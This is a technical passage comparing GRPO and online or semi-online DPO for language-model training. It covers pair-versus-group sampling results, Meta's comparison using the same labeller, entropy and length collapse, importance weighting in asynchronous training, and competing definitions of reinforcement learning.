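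$$\sqrt{\hat a(1-\hat a)}\;\big(\bar g^+ - \bar g^-\big)$$

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives the same expression and concludes that GRPO and DPO are equivalent up to positive weights on pairs of responses. This is correct, but the weights and the pairs they apply to determine the final policy, so the equivalence is little help in predicting how the two methods will perform. It also holds for offline DPO on old pairs, which often leads to a much worse policy.

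Suppose the policy samples two answers to a prompt, and let $a$ be the probability that it answers correctly. A right answer has an advantage of +1 if the other answer is wrong, which happens with probability $1-a$, and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer has an advantage of −1 if the other is right, which happens with probability $a$, and 0 otherwise. The expected advantages are therefore $1-a$ and $-a$, as Wu and colleagues prove. These equal the reward minus the true average reward, so the average update is $\nabla_\theta a$, the ordinary policy gradient of accuracy, even though two answers give a noisy baseline for each prompt.

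With one right and one wrong answer, GRPO's update is a standard policy gradient that also contrasts the two answers. When the policy equals its reference, online DPO on the same two answers makes the same update multiplied by $\beta$. This identity supports both the description "GRPO is secretly DPO" and the description "online DPO is secretly a policy gradient".

Larger groups change how much each prompt matters. The difference between the average gradients of right and wrong answers is $\nabla_\theta a/\big(a(1-a)\big)$, so in the limit of a very large group the updates are

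$$\text{GRPO:}\;\; \frac{\nabla_\theta a}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO, one right and one wrong answer:}\;\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\frac{\nabla_\theta a}{a(1-a)}$$

GRPO gives a prompt that the policy gets right 5% of the time 2.3 times the weight of one that it gets right half the time, and DPO gives it 5.3 times the weight. With two answers per prompt, the weights are equal. DPO applied to one right and one wrong answer from a large pool therefore favours hard problems even more than GRPO does. Wu and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such rescaling helps.

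They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On average over five benchmarks, GRPO with two answers per prompt kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16, using an eighth of the generated answers and 21% of the training time. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the MATH dataset reached 75.2% on MATH-500 after 2.4 hours with two answers per prompt, compared with 75.9% after 9.3 hours with 16.

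Some of the losses from using pairs were larger than the average. With a second training set, the same model scored 64.8% on the AMC competition problems with pairs and 69.7% with groups of 16. For one of the smaller models, the chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem at least once in 32 attempts was 46.8% with pairs and 56.4% with larger groups. However, the Qwen model trained on MATH scored 4.6 points higher with pairs on the same measure.

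Pairs should struggle on hard problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two mainly when the model succeeds between 30% and 70% of the time. At a success rate of 10%, both answers are wrong in 81% of pairs. Wu and colleagues argue, however, that many small groups are as likely to contain a success as a few large ones. This holds when the total number of answers is the same. At a success rate of 1%, one group of 16 and eight groups of two both have about a 15% chance of producing a usable contrast. But in the main experiment, the runs with pairs had only an eighth as many answers as the runs with groups of 16. When Wu and colleagues generated replacements for the discarded pairs and trained for longer, pairs did better than groups of 16 on MATH in less time.

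The theory of why contrast helps is less settled than the results. Wu and colleagues describe the wrong answer as a *control variate*, a quantity subtracted from another to cancel the noise they share. This requires the gradients of the right and wrong answers to be positively correlated. Two independently sampled answers to the same prompt have uncorrelated gradients, so any shared noise must come from differences between prompts. Calandriello and colleagues proved a related result, that updating on both responses has no more variance than updating on one, but only under a condition that is not guaranteed to hold for every model or preference.

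### DPO and GRPO with the same labeller

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared the methods directly by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO and with DPO at several values of $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. All methods used the same labeller for each task. The program Math-Verify checked answers to mathematics problems, and the open reward model Athene-RM-8B scored responses to requests that users had sent to ChatGPT.

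For mathematics, DPO trained on one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, and for chat it trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Even the offline runs used responses from the starting model, with labels from the same source as the online runs, so the comparison avoids the change of labeller that complicated earlier studies.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
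|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | | |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Generating new responses during training improved DPO by about 5 points on mathematics and 30 on AlpacaEval 2. The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered much less. They scored about the same on mathematics. On chat, online DPO was 8 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2, while GRPO was 4 points ahead on Arena-Hard.

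Semi-online DPO did as well as online DPO on mathematics, even when the generating model was up to 100 updates old. On chat, semi-online DPO with $s = 10$ nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but was 7 points behind on Arena-Hard, and $s = 100$ was too unstable to use. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates made a full pass over the data, the usual length of a round in iterative DPO.

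Lanchantin and colleagues' training settings help explain the tie on mathematics. In the semi-online and online runs for this task, they updated the reference policy whenever they refreshed the generating model, so at $s = 1$ the current, generating and reference policies are identical before every update. The margin is therefore always zero and the weight $\beta/2$, and each step contrasts a right answer with a wrong one in the same way as GRPO. DPO and GRPO still differed in how many answers they used and how they weighted prompts, but the experiment was closer to comparing two policy gradients than two kinds of algorithm.

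The moving reference also weakens the comparison with offline DPO on mathematics, because the offline run kept its reference fixed. The chat experiments fixed the reference in every run, so they give clearer evidence that fresh responses help. They used a $\beta$ of only 0.01, so the difference in log ratios has to reach 100 before the margin is 1 and the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Online DPO therefore probably stayed close to a policy gradient for much of the training.

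Other changes to the loss also made little difference. Training on every combination of a right and a wrong answer did no better than training on one random pair, and adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss did not help either. GRPO scored 55.7 on Math500 with groups of 4, 58.1 with 8 and 57.6 with 12. These results are consistent with Wu and colleagues' view that very large groups are unnecessary, though four answers were slightly too few here.

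The choice of labeller mattered more. Online DPO on chat alone, with the reward model as labeller, lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on mathematics alone raised the Math500 score to 58.7 but brought the Arena-Hard score only to 34.9. Training on both tasks, each with its own labeller, gave 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

### Collapse during online training

Online DPO was sometimes unstable. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics with a fixed reference policy, responses could become extremely short and accuracy fell. The model's shorter answers were initially correct more often than its longer ones, so training on the preference pairs favored short answers, and the model shortened them too much once training became unstable. With a moving reference, responses gradually grew longer and accuracy improved. This is surprising if a fixed reference is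 meant to keep the policy from drifting.

On chat tasks, answers grew longer instead, because the reward model scored long answers higher. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward. They also made DPO more stable by raising a constant in the optimiser that limits how strongly it amplifies small gradients.

Entropy collapse was another problem for online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO. On mathematics, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply with all three, meaning that the policy became much more certain of each token and its answers less varied. Replacing GRPO with online or semi-online DPO therefore does not avoid the problem, and a bonus for higher entropy did not reliably prevent it. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but the measurement used stored responses from the starting model and could have missed one. Entropy fell less on chat,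 where rewards were not simply right or wrong.

All the results come from one starting model with 8 billion parameters. The standard errors on Math500, about 1.1 to 1.6 points, reflect repeated sampling of answers from a trained model, not repeated training runs. Differences of a point or two between the online methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the gap between these methods and offline training is large enough to take seriously.

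### Training while the samples are being generated

Semi-online DPO is useful because generating text is slow. If the policy does not need the newest responses, some processors can keep generating text while others train. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch et al., 2024) presented this as a faster and more efficient form of off-policy RLHF. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar arrangement and reports much higher throughput than alternating between generation and training on the same machines. With losses designed for on-policy data, training was stable when the generating model was refreshed at short intervals, such as 1 to 4.

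Policy gradients need *importance weighting* to correct for older samples. It multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. For whole responses, these ratios can become extreme. A 500-token response has a weight of 145 if every token has become 1% more likely, and 0.007 if every token has become 1% less likely.

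Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few such samples can dominate an update with REINFORCE or GRPO. They measured this with the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Ten samples with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 10. If one has a weight of 50 and the others 0.1 each, the ESS is about 1.04, so the update is hardly more reliable than one based on a single response. The method lowers the learning rate when the ESS falls and chooses a baseline that minimises variance. It kept training stable on mathematics and general reasoning with samples up to 128 updates old.

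DPO's loss has no importance weights, so it avoids this source of noise. Old samples are still not as good as new ones, however. The derivation of the policy-gradient step does not hold when another policy wrote the responses, and Tang and colleagues' shuffled run showed how much progress IPO could lose when the responses were far from the current policy.

It is also unclear whether DPO tolerates old samples better than GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only at $s = 1$ because they knew of no proof that its correction remains valid for an advantage computed over a whole response. Later work makes on-policy sampling look less essential to reinforcement learning. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports an off-policy method that matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, and needed considerably fewer samples. *ASymPO* (2026) proposes a form of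 asynchronous policy optimisation that, like DPO's loss, uses no information about the policy that generated the samples.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* points out another practical problem with GRPO, which cannot compute any advantage until the slowest response in the group is finished. By then, the others may be out of date. DPO also has to wait until it can form a pair, so using a single response per update would mean giving up the direct comparison both methods depend on.

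### What counts as reinforcement learning

Researchers use different criteria for what counts as reinforcement learning, often without stating them. Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "RL-free" because of its optimiser. Lanchantin and colleagues include DPO among reinforcement-learning methods in their abstract, but in the description of their software, "RL" refers only to GRPO, and DPO is called "preference optimization". The table applies the main criteria to offline DPO, online DPO and a form of GRPO that almost everyone calls reinforcement learning.

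| Criterion | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is to maximise expected reward, usually with a KL penalty | yes, under Bradley-Terry | yes, under Bradley-Terry | yes |
| The policy learns from evaluations of its own new responses | no | yes | yes |
| The average update follows a policy gradient | at most at the first step | exactly when policy and reference are equal, approximately nearby | yes, apart from rescaling and clipping |
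| Training uses a separate learned reward model | no | depends on the labeller | no |
| Training uses a value function | no | no | no |

The broadest criterion defines reinforcement learning by its goal. By that standard, DPO was always reinforcement learning, and making it online changed only the data. This fits DPO's original derivation, but "reinforcement learning" then no longer distinguishes trial and error from fitting a fixed dataset.

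A definition of reinforcement learning that requires the components of InstructGPT would be too narrow. It would exclude GRPO with Math-Verify, which Lanchantin and colleagues use as their example of reinforcement learning, because that method has neither a reward model nor a value function. Online DPO with Athene-RM-8B, by contrast, has a separate learned reward model.

If reinforcement learning means learning from evaluations of the model's own responses, it includes online DPO and GRPO but excludes SPIN, which samples from the policy without evaluating the samples. This definition also excludes offline methods, which learn from stored experience and have long been considered reinforcement learning. Calandriello and colleagues consider the difference between online and offline training more relevant in practice than the difference between reinforcement and supervised learning. Lanchantin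 and colleagues' results support this view, since fresh responses helped on all three benchmarks in the table, while changing the optimiser helped on one chat benchmark and hurt on another.

The policy-gradient criterion is the strictest, and whether online DPO meets it depends on whether the reference policy changes during training. In the mathematics runs, the reference policy changed with every update, and online DPO met the criterion throughout. With a fixed reference policy, online DPO meets the criterion at the first step and then gradually departs from it, faster for larger $\beta$.
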